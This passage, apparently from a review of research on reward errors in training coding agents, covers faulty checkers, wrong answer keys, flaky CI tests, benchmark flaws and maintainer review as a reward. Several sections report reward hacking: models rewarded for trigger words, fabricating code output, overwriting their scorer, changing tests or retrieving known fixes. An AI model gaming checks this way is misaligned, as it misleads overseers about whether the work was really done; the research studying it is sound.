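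This seems to contradict Rad and colleagues. In their full model, which allows many kinds of good and bad solutions, the bad share still vanishes whenever J is positive. Their proof assumes what they call block symmetry, meaning that at any moment all bad kinds share one average advantage and all good kinds share another. Error rates may vary over time, but not between bad kinds. A bad kind that always passes breaks this assumption. The remaining bad solutions here concentrate on that one kind instead of spreading evenly across the bad kinds, as they do in Rad and colleagues' model.

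The takeover can be very slow. In the equations, a kind's growth depends on both its advantage and how common it already is, so the good solutions pull ahead first. In a numerical solution for this example, without block symmetry, the always-passing kind first shrinks from 5% of attempts to about 1%, then slowly grows back and, with enough training, takes over. A real run might stop long before that, and its developers would see only a successful model with a rare fault. If the always-passing kind had started out as common as the good solutions, it would have led from the beginning.

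Correcting for the known error rates doesn't help either, because a good solution then earns 1.0 on average and the always-passing kind earns 1.09.

### Why random errors average out and systematic ones do not

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that errors in the reward merely slow training. It calls errors random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if that chance also depends on other features of the question or answer, such as whether the answer contains a certain word.

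Over many attempts, random errors don't teach the model to favour one kind of bad solution over another, because a bad attempt may pass by luck but the next one like it fails. With 100 attempts, chance typically shifts a measured pass rate of 95% by about two percentage points. With 10,000 attempts, the shift is about 0.2 points. A kind of bad solution that always passes keeps its five-point lead over that 95% however many attempts there are. More data therefore removes the harm from random errors but makes a systematic error easier to learn.

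Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the correct answer is always known, and built specific errors into the checker. After 500 updates, they tested the models on 500 new sums.

| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B correct | OLMo3-7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
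| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models had scored 20.6% and 16.2% before training, so training with the last checker made them far worse. The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the sum properly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and then made up its output.

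The researchers explain the difference with two quantities that can be measured before training: how often the trigger already appears, and whether attempts containing it are better or worse than average. A common trigger leads to collapse if those attempts are worse than average and to a plateau if they are better. Rare triggers found in worse attempts usually die out, much as the always-passing kind at first shrinks in the example.

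The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the models ended up performing. A checker that accepted near misses only above the true answer, or only below it, initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. Models trained with the one-sided checker still ended up worse, probably because its reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

For a model to exploit a trigger, the trigger must also earn more reward than doing the task properly. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse and then recovered, likely because 80% was above its initial success rate on the sums but below the rate it could reach with training.

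Systematic false negatives did less damage. In one test the checker rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The rejections delayed its progress but did not stop it. But if a checker rejects everything in some area of work, the model cannot avoid the error and learns nothing there.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors can also come from the question itself. If its reference answer is wrong, every attempt is judged against that answer, so making more attempts doesn't average out the error.

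Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that some earlier evidence of robustness came from bad data. They trained a Qwen model on a well-known dataset of supposedly wrong maths answers that the same model had produced before training. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct or could not be ruled out. After they removed these, the model trained only on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When half of the answers were wrong, Cai and colleagues' forward correction was no real improvement over uncorrected training.

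They also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They found and fixed errors in 372 of 600 randomly sampled exercises in writing database queries. Five models trained on the original exercises scored 5 to 12% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* suggests that such errors matter more than random ones because a wrong label can affect training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it. The model will rarely match an arbitrary wrong number, so it mostly learns nothing from that question. It will often match a wrong answer that it already tends to give, so training reinforces the mistake. Gupta and Joshi convincingly reconcile the conflicting results on this point. The optimistic studies flipped verdicts at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that followed the model's own errors.

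### Reward hacking and changing error rates

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat. The check has to accept some kind of bad work, the model has to produce that work at least occasionally, and the work has to earn more reward than the alternatives. Ordinary training then makes that work more common, just as it would a good technique.

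Language models that act as judges have many such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A model can also learn to overwrite the program that scores it. In one study, early attempts failed and the behaviour became less common, but it later returned and succeeded, most readily where the model rarely earned reward honestly.

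Not every gap in a check leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined training on programming exercises whose real tests let some wrong code through. It found that the leaks inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the amount of wrong code passing did not grow over 800 updates. The model apparently could not learn to target these leaks.

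When a model can learn to exploit a gap in the checker, the error rate measured before training soon becomes useless. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with a checker that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 updates. By then almost every attempt earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. Using a perfect checker for one update in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it for one update in two. Even then, the models usually kept including the trigger for false positives alongside the correct work.

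A checker's error rates can change without any hacking, because a stronger model makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These rates were measured outside training, and it is still a hypothesis that checkers with a reference answer weaken in the same way.

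The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None examined training with faulty checks on long agent tasks, such as changing a real codebase. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward.

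## Automated checks: local tests and continuous integration

An agent usually goes through automated checks from quickest to slowest, starting with the compiler or type checker, then a linter, then the tests it runs itself, and finally CI. Each check covers more of the work than the one before but also has more ways to be wrong, because a compiler applies fixed rules, while a test result depends on what somebody chose to test and on the machine that runs it.

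### Compilers, type checkers and linters

A compiler translates source code into a form the computer can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Code that passes a compiler or type checker is free of certain mistakes, even in lines that no test runs, but it may still not do what anyone wanted. The shop's new query could have returned another customer's orders and still passed the type check, because the wrong list of orders has the same type as the right one.

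A linter searches code for patterns that often cause trouble or break a project's style rules, such as a variable that nothing uses. A pass shows only that the code has none of those patterns. A failure is weak evidence of a bug, since much of what linters flag has no effect on how the program behaves. An agent can often silence a warning by adding a comment that makes the linter skip the line.

Because these checks take seconds, they can give a verdict on every edit, even in a run that lasts hours. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, turns such verdicts into a step-by-step reward. (A language server is the program that supplies a code editor with error messages and finds where each name is defined.) With the weights from Zhang's worked examples, the score of the project after step t is

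Φₜ = −0.5 × Dₜ + 0.4 × Sₜ + 0.1 × Aₜ

D is the number of errors and warnings. S runs from 0 to 1 and records whether the planned edit has passed checks that it is safe to apply. A, also between 0 and 1, is the tool's confidence that it has found the code the agent meant. The reward for a step is the change in Φ, minus 0.5 if the tool reports an error of its own, such as an edit it can't apply.

Suppose an agent renames a function and errors fall from 5 to 2, S rises from 0 to 1 and A rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The step earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. A step that improves nothing and ends in a conflict earns −0.5. Zhang counts a change in D only if both counts cover the same part of the code, so an agent can't raise its score by checking a smaller part.

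Apart from the penalties for tool errors, the step rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so an agent gains nothing by introducing five errors and then fixing them. Zhang builds on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which shows that adding a reward of this form doesn't change the best policy. When runs end, this holds only if they all finish at the same score, for instance because the trainer resets Φ to zero. Without the reset, the total reward is still higher for runs that end with fewer errors, and deleting a function that contains three errors improves D as much as repairing it. Zhang intends the reward to be used alongside one for completing the task, and reports no training experiment, so it is unknown how much it would speed up learning.

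### Local tests: when quick feedback does harm

A test runs part of a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. A pass proves that the code gave the expected result on those inputs, but the expectation may be wrong or incomplete, especially if the agent wrote it. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks the empty list may fix the ordinary case, write a test for that case and see the test pass.

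Their system, ExecCritic, uses two agents. One writes a test from the bug report without seeing any attempted fix, and the other repairs the code but can't change the test. The system uses a test only if it runs properly and fails on the unrepaired code. When a repair fails the test, the repair agent sees the output and may revise the repair up to five times. The system submits the first repair that passes. Tao and colleagues evaluated ExecCritic on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from twelve Python projects, which scores each submission with its own hidden tests.

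Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model. Without tests, the repair agent solved 61.2% of the tasks. With tests written by the same model it solved 57.3%, and with tests from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol it solved 65.3%. Immediate feedback from weak tests was therefore worse than no feedback. Qwen wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix for only 22.2% of the tasks, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

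The drop in the solve rate must come from false rejections, in which a correct first repair failed a faulty test and the agent then changed it into an incorrect one. When a bad first repair passes a weak test, the system misses a chance to fix it, but this doesn't lower the solve rate because the system would have submitted the same repair without a test.

Tao and colleagues next trained the two agents separately. The test agent first imitated 5,000 runs by a stronger model, which raised its score from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. The agent earned a reward only if its test failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix. The reward was larger if the test also correctly sorted up to eight other repairs into good and bad. Sorting accuracy was the average of the share of good repairs accepted and the share of bad ones rejected, which equals (1 + J)/2.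 Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage made little progress, probably because most early attempts earned the same reward.

The repair agent earned 1.5 for solving a task on the first attempt, 1.0 for solving it after revision and at most 0.2 otherwise. The solve rates on SWE-bench Verified were as follows.

| Who wrote the test | Repair agent before training | Repair agent after training |
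|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen before training | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen after training | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark itself | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Even after the repair agent was trained, weak tests lowered its score by 3.7 points. Faulty tests also did some harm when they supplied the reward in training. A repair agent trained on generated tests reached 70.9%, compared with 72.6% for one trained on the benchmark's kind of test. The full system scored 11.4 points higher than the starting model, partly because it used more computing to write tests and revise repairs. The test agent was trained only on Python, and 66.7% of its tests were valid on Rust but only 2.4% on Java.

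Even a valid test returns only a pass or a fail, so it doesn't distinguish a careful solution from a barely adequate one. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the probability that an agent had solved a task from the record of its run, without executing any code. Using this estimate in training raised the solve rate by 3 points over tests alone. The model was trained on runs labelled by tests, so its estimates are not independent of those tests and may repeat their mistakes.

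Shum and colleagues also found that how well a checker picks the best of many attempts does not reliably predict how useful it is in training. Two early versions of their estimator improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with the first and collapsed with the second. Unlike selection, which depends only on the highest-scoring attempt, training uses the scores of all attempts. The second version was worse at separating successes from failures across all of them, and its probabilities were further from the true success rates.

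### Errors in the benchmarks' own tests

The solve rates above are only as reliable as SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 5 to 10% of its tasks are invalid. They examined by hand 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. These unsolved tasks make up about 17% of the benchmark, so applying that rate to all of them gives about 6% of the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

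OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests or descriptions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, which is above Epoch AI's upper estimate. The 16% is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362 problems.

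Part of the remaining difference may come from effort, since at least six engineers reviewed each problem for OpenAI. Another part may come from Epoch AI's assumption that systems fail invalid tasks, because a model can pass a flawed test if it remembers the original fix from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them it recalled the required parameter from the project's release notes in its reasoning. ExecCritic's results fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, working with its own tests, solved 85.7% of the benchmark, more than the 84% that would be solvable if all 82 flawed problems were impossible.

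Most of the flaws that OpenAI found cause false rejections. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix without that function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One such task comes from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one. If tests like these were used as a training reward, the agent would usually learn nothing, because every attempt would fail. When some attempts do pass, the reward may well be for memory or a lucky guess.

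OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit also found tests that are too lenient, covering so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes. Human reviewers marked this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and OpenAI's automated review did so in 4.1%. Both audits of SWE-bench Verified began with problems that models had failed, so they were unlikely to find such tests. Brand and Denain note that a patch can pass while introducing new bugs. A passing patch may also fall short of what maintainers would merge, a gap that the evaluation group METR has measured.

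Cleaning up the tests appears to be worthwhile even when it means discarding many tasks. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built training tasks by removing a working feature from an open-source project and asking an agent to restore it. They ran each task's tests in six fresh containers, and the tests had to fail both times with the feature missing and pass all four times with the original code in place. Other agents then attempted the tasks, and a reviewing agent looked for correct solutions that had failed and incorrect ones that had passed. Training on 3,000 of the remaining tasks gave better results on three benchmarks than training on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned or filtered. The filter also removed tasks that were always or never solved in trial attempts, so better tests may account for only part of the gain.

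### When the reward comes apart from the work

A well-written test can still produce the wrong reward if the agent takes a shortcut or the environment is faulty. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, recorded both problems while training coding agents, before they added defences. Some runs earned their reward by finding the known fix or changing the tests. The incidence of individual shortcuts ranged from about 2% to about 20%. Faults in the environment also sometimes made the reward unrelated to the agent's work. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading program applied the reference solution itself. Other tasks had incomplete builds or needed a network connection during grading.

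Training reinforces the shortcuts. The environment's failures are closer to random noise, since an agent usually can't cause them, but they can still mislead the people running the training. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the score on held-out tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because the set-up was failing and only 60 of 172 attempts reached the tests, not because the model had become worse.

Du and colleagues responded by withholding the tests until grading, hiding the project's history, restricting network access and storing in advance the libraries that the tests need. They also left out of training the runs that ended in infrastructure failures, which made up between 2.4% and 7.1% of runs, depending on the software around the model. Where these failures are mostly timeouts, excluding them may favour short tasks over long ones, much as discarding old data does.

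The defences can also cause errors. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when grading runs offline with only the libraries that the reference solution uses. They selected 11 tasks in which the reference solution changes a library, and it passed on all 11. Of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted, 6 failed every time but passed once the researchers supplied the library versions they used. Because these patches failed consistently, reruns would not have revealed the error. The researchers chose these tasks because they were likely to show the problem, so the result doesn't indicate how common it is.

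### What CI adds and what it costs

CI builds the project on a clean machine, so a change that depends on something specific to the agent's machine fails. It also runs tests from parts of the project that the agent never opened, often on several operating systems, and tests the change together with other people's recent work. Suppose a colleague renames a function while an agent adds a new call to it under the old name. Each change passes its own tests and the edits don't overlap, but together they break the build.

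*Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenStack, a large family of open-source cloud projects, tests every new version of a change during review and tests the change again just before merging it. A change that fails the second run must go through the first again. Passing the second run shows that the change works with the current project on the platforms tested, to the extent that the project's tests cover it.

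These runs are often fast. Ge and Zhang (2026) collected almost 4.9 million CI builds from 1,960 public Java projects for *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*. Builds that nobody reran took a median of 2 minutes, close to CircleCI's figure, and a mean of about 18 minutes. Waiting for approval can take much longer. On GitHub, a maintainer has to approve builds from first-time contributors, and about 103,000 such builds waited a median of 1.5 hours and a mean of 20 hours. The same rule could delay an agent that works from a new account.

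Slow tests matter less when the agent itself is slow. In Du and colleagues' training, grading an agent's run took a median of 4.1 seconds, although one run in a hundred needed more than 15 minutes. Grading accounted for only 3.9% of the average run's time, compared with 91.3% for the agent's own work, so faster tests would hardly have shortened the training.

### Flaky tests and reruns

A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code, so its failure may be unrelated to the change under test. Xiao and colleagues cite figures from Google, which spent 2% to 16% of its computing resources rerunning flaky tests. When test results at Google went from pass to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. Microsoft estimated that investigating such failures cost about $7.2 million for a single product.

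Newer data show the same problem in public projects. Ge and Zhang found 52,610 rerun builds, excluding those that had waited for approval, and 67.7% of them both passed and failed on unchanged code. These flaky builds are only 0.7% of all builds, but the true share must be higher because flakiness shows only when someone reruns a build. Besides flaky tests, the most common causes were network problems and trouble fetching libraries. In OpenStack, where projects share tests, one flaky test affected 16 projects and accounted for 201 failures in a year.

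A small rate of flakiness per test becomes a large one for a whole suite. Suppose each test wrongly fails in 1% of runs, independently of the others. A correct change passes a suite of n tests with probability 0.99ⁿ. This is 90% for 10 tests, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. If one change in ten really breaks something and the suite of 100 tests always catches it, 85% of all failures are still false alarms. (The similarity to Google's 84% is a coincidence.)

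Rerunning only the failed tests makes a good change much less likely to be blocked. In the suite of 100, about one test per run fails by chance. If the suite takes 30 minutes and the tests run one after another, repeating that test adds about 18 seconds on average. A good change is now blocked only if the same test fails twice in a row, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening for any given test. But reruns also let through more faults that appear only some of the time, such as an error that depends on which of two processes finishes first. The last column of the table assumes a fault that makes one test fail in 30% of runs.

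| Reruns allowed for each failed test | Good changes accepted | Changes accepted with a fault that always shows | Changes accepted with a fault that shows 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 0% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0% | 97.3% |

Reruns make a poor check nearly perfect for faults that always show, but less informative for the intermittent fault, where J falls from 0.11 to 0.03. The check then accepts such faults nearly every time, a systematic error that more training data doesn't average out. An agent that decides when to rerun a test could also learn to repeat it until it passes.

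Reruns cause much longer delays when people have to start them. Ge and Zhang measured the time from the start of the first run to the end of the last, and found a median of 2 hours for rerun builds, compared with 2 minutes for the rest. In 29% of the flaky builds, one rerun was not enough to change the outcome, and a few needed up to 20 reruns.

Flaky tests that rarely fail are hard to find in advance. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) notes that if a test fails with probability p, the probability that n runs expose it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, even 1,000 runs expose the test less than 10% of the time. Yet each test in a suite of 500 needs a failure rate about that low for the suite to pass 95% of correct changes without reruns. Requiring four passing runs, as Ye and colleagues did, would catch only 34% of tests that fail 10%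 of the time. The quantum software study therefore recommends a few reruns for each change, more in nightly testing and the most before a release.

Tests in fixed, isolated containers can be far more stable than CI on live projects. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself and keeps versions according to their test results. They ran each evaluation three times with normal computing power and three times with a sixteenth of it. Only two evaluations had different verdicts across the normal runs, and the reduced power affected only those two.

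Another 23, or 1.19%, contradicted the archived verdict in all six runs. Of these, 7 followed a revision of the list of required tests, and 9 involved tests that needed the internet, which the rerun had blocked. The last 7 had no known cause and disappeared on a second machine. None of this changed which version of the agent came out best or how the three variants of the system ranked. But the best version had a wide lead, solving 100 tasks to the runner-up's 87, so the result offers little reassurance about close decisions. It also doesn't show what would have happened if a wrong verdict early in the search had sent the agent's development in another direction.

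### CI failures in agents' pull requests

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined CI results for the 33,596 agent pull requests that Kraishan also studied. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge, which would lower the average merge rate from 71.5% to about 68%. The estimate adjusts for the size of the change and the amount of review, but hard tasks may cause both failed checks and rejections. It also doesn't adjust for which agent made the change, although maintainers merged 83% of OpenAI Codex's pull requests and only 43% of GitHub Copilot's. The researchers counted failures on the last version of each pull request, so problems that an agent had already fixed don't appear.

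They also read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests to find the main reason for each rejection. A failed build or test was the reason in 99 cases, and an incorrect or incomplete solution in another 34. Most were rejected for reasons outside the code, including 142 that duplicated another pull request and 228 that were closed without any meaningful human response.

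## Human review as a reward

A reward based on merges combines several factors into one number. Whether a project accepts a change now depends on the code's correctness, but also on its readability, the project's plans and whether anybody has time to review it. For example, a maintainer may be right to close a pull request because a colleague has already fixed the bug, but that decision is hardly evidence about the agent's code.

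### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainer

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with the benchmark's automated tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents ran on five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from a small side check, the maintainers saw only pull requests that had passed the tests. They accepted each pull request or requested changes, gave their main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close each was to being mergeable.

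METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people, but not which ones. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes.

The agents' attempts passed the tests 34.9 percentage points more often than the maintainers accepted them. METR then divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, the rate at which they accepted the human changes, so that matching the human rate would score 100%. This narrowed the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

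The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Let a be the share of test-passing changes they accept, about 39% here, and f the share of bad ones they let through. The share that is really good is then

g = (a − f) / (0.68 − f)

With f = 0, 58% of the test-passing changes are good. If maintainers also let through one bad change in ten, only 51% are good. On the other hand, METR assumed that maintainers would have refused every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found a valid change among the failures for only one task. But it didn't pick those tasks at random, and OpenAI's audit found many tests in the benchmark that reject correct work. The gap would be narrower if more of the failed changes were valid.

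Maintainers rejected changes that didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from its predecessor, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. A reward based on tests would have reflected Opus 4's improvement but little of Sonnet 4.5's.

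The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. METR notes that the maintainers had no CI results, were judging old issues and may have recognised some of the human changes. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can normally revise their work, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of passing review. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

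METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. In an earlier and much smaller study, METR staff counted missing tests against the agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the reference tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the 15 pull requests the staff reviewed was ready to merge. All four that had passed the reference tests lacked adequate tests of their own. The staff estimated that these four would take 26 minutes to fix on average, so a rejected pull request may have a wrong solution or may need only about half an hour's more work.

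### How consistent reviewers are

The 68% also measures the maintainers' accuracy as reviewers. If all the changes the projects had merged were good, the maintainers' false-negative rate was 32%, so their Youden's index is at most 0.68, even if they never accepted bad work.

Most of these refusals seem to have been about details. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. A graded score therefore keeps information that a yes-or-no decision loses. Even when METR counted every test-passing change rated above 80% as a success, the models' success rate was still roughly half what it was under the tests alone.

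If two reviewers each independently accepted 68% of good changes, they would disagree on 2 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 44% of them. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) examined 49,694 reviews from two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. Depending on the community, 15% to 37% of the patch revisions studied received both positive and negative scores. That is below 44%, but reviewers there can see each other's votes, so the votes aren't independent.

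Patches with positive and negative scores of equal strength got merged 71% of the time. In 70% of the split cases, the positive score came first. A learner that took the first vote as its reward would therefore often get a different label from one that waited for the second vote or the merge. Averaging several opinions would help, but *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) reports that open-source changes get only one or two reviewers on average. It also reports that experienced reviewers tend to agree more.

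### Errors that follow a pattern

Random disagreement is less of a worry for training than errors that a model can learn. Such errors can arise when reviewers' standards drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. (The rest weren't all rejections, because many reviews end in comments without a verdict.) Suppose a router compares two equally good models by approval rate, and the team used one when its reviewers were new to agents and the other a few months later. The later model could look 14 points better only because of when it was used.

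Reviewers may also respond to how code looks. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads, in which programmers often complain that polished, idiomatic code makes reviewers less careful. These are opinions, and the researchers describe their theory as untested. If the programmers are right, training on approvals would reward polish whether or not the code works, much as Egashira and colleagues' faulty checker rewarded the word "Certainly".

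*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they start with less trust in AI-written pull requests and give more weight to the expertise of whoever prompted the agent. If they act on this, the same code earns different rewards depending on who asked for it.

Some faults don't show when a reviewer reads the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. The tests that came with the fixes were little help, since in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the unfixed code. The shop's reviewer likewise had a query that looked faster but no measurement of how the index would affect the billing job.

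### If every rejection counted as −1

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests from popular public projects. Two people classified each one independently, with close agreement.

Only 35.7% of the rejections showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had workflow causes, including duplicates, superseded work and inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Agent failures could therefore account for anywhere from 36% to 69% of the rejections, depending on what happened in the unexplained cases.

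*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) reports a similar figure for 326 unmerged bug fixes. Failed tests, wrong or incomplete fixes, and build or deployment failures together accounted for 38.6% of them. The largest single cause, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. The two studies draw on the same public collection of agents' work, so they don't independently confirm each other.

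A learner that received −1 for every rejection would become less likely to repeat the actions that led to a correct but late fix, just as it would for a broken fix. In simulated training with the group-comparison method, this might cancel out, because every attempt at a duplicate task would receive the same penalty. A live project usually allows one attempt per task, so the baseline has to come from other tasks, and the agent is penalised for working on popular bugs or in projects with slow maintainers.

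When a change is rejected because a colleague has already fixed the problem, the agent couldn't have avoided the rejection by writing better code. Penalizing the agent would instead discourage other things that correlate with rejection, such as larger changes. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that larger changes are less likely to be merged, even after controlling for the agent and the amount of review. An agent could therefore raise its average reward by attempting smaller changes.

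The causes of rejection differ enough between agents to distort a comparison of their rejection rates. The table below shows each agent's rejection rate among the 9,799 human-reviewed pull requests in Peralta and colleagues' data, along with the causes they found in their sample.

| Agent | All rejections | Clear agent failures | Clear failures plus unexplained rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 46% | 11% | 25% |
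| OpenAI Codex | 29% | 14% | 24% |

A router that used raw rejections would strongly favor Codex, but the difference between the agents disappears once rejections with workflow causes are excluded. The samples are too small, and the projects too different, to rank the agents on the remaining rejections. However, an agent can be at fault for a workflow rejection. In the sample that Alam and colleagues read, 27 of Devin's 50 unmerged fixes had been closed for inactivity, and it is reasonable to penalize an agent somewhat if it stops answering its reviewers.

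The problem is milder for merges. Peralta and colleagues found visible reviewer involvement in 15.4% of the merged pull requests. Half of these merged after the agent revised its work in response to feedback, and the other half after a reviewer added commits. Giving the agent a reward of +1 for a pull request in the second group credits it with the reviewer's fixes.

It would be safer to give −1 only where there is evidence of a fault and to leave out unexplained rejections, as Peralta and colleagues recommend for evaluations. This would discard nearly two thirds of the rejections, and somebody would have to read the discussions to sort them.

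### Waiting for a decision, and merging without one

Review delays are skewed by a minority of pull requests that wait a very long time. Nachuma and Zibran measured the time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it. The median was under an hour for OpenAI Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot, but the means were about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for the other two. The true means are higher still, because 6.9% of all the pull requests were open when the data ended and so had no decision time.

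For the router that assigns two tasks an hour, a 13-hour wait is 26 decisions and an 80-hour wait is 160. The typical review therefore arrives soon enough to learn from, but the slow ones arrive after the router has made many more assignments. Leaving out pull requests that are still undecided biases the record, as it did with Chapelle's purchases. The size of the bias depends on the agent, since Copilot had a notably larger share of open pull requests.

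Some merges involve no review, although review of agents' work has become much more common since mid-2025. By February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues found, only about 12% of agents' merged pull requests had no human review, close to the steady 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge rose over the same period, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. A merge from mid-2025 is thus a different kind of label from a merge in 2026, and a training set that mixes them treats "nobody looked" and "somebody approved" as the same verdict. (Some people may have reviewed the code outside GitHub, where the study couldn't see it.)

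Among projects that merge without review, agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, compared with 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. Reviewing tests least is a problem if they later supply a reward, because bad code will keep passing a weak test that nobody read.

It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer. Averaged over projects and the whole period, 34.5% of agents' merged changes had no human review, and in another 40.1% the only person involved was the pull request's author, typically the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as a reviewer, about 66% of agents' changes got an independent review, more than the 48% of human changes that a second person looked at. If the agent is treated as the developer's tool, 25% of agents' changes got an independent review.

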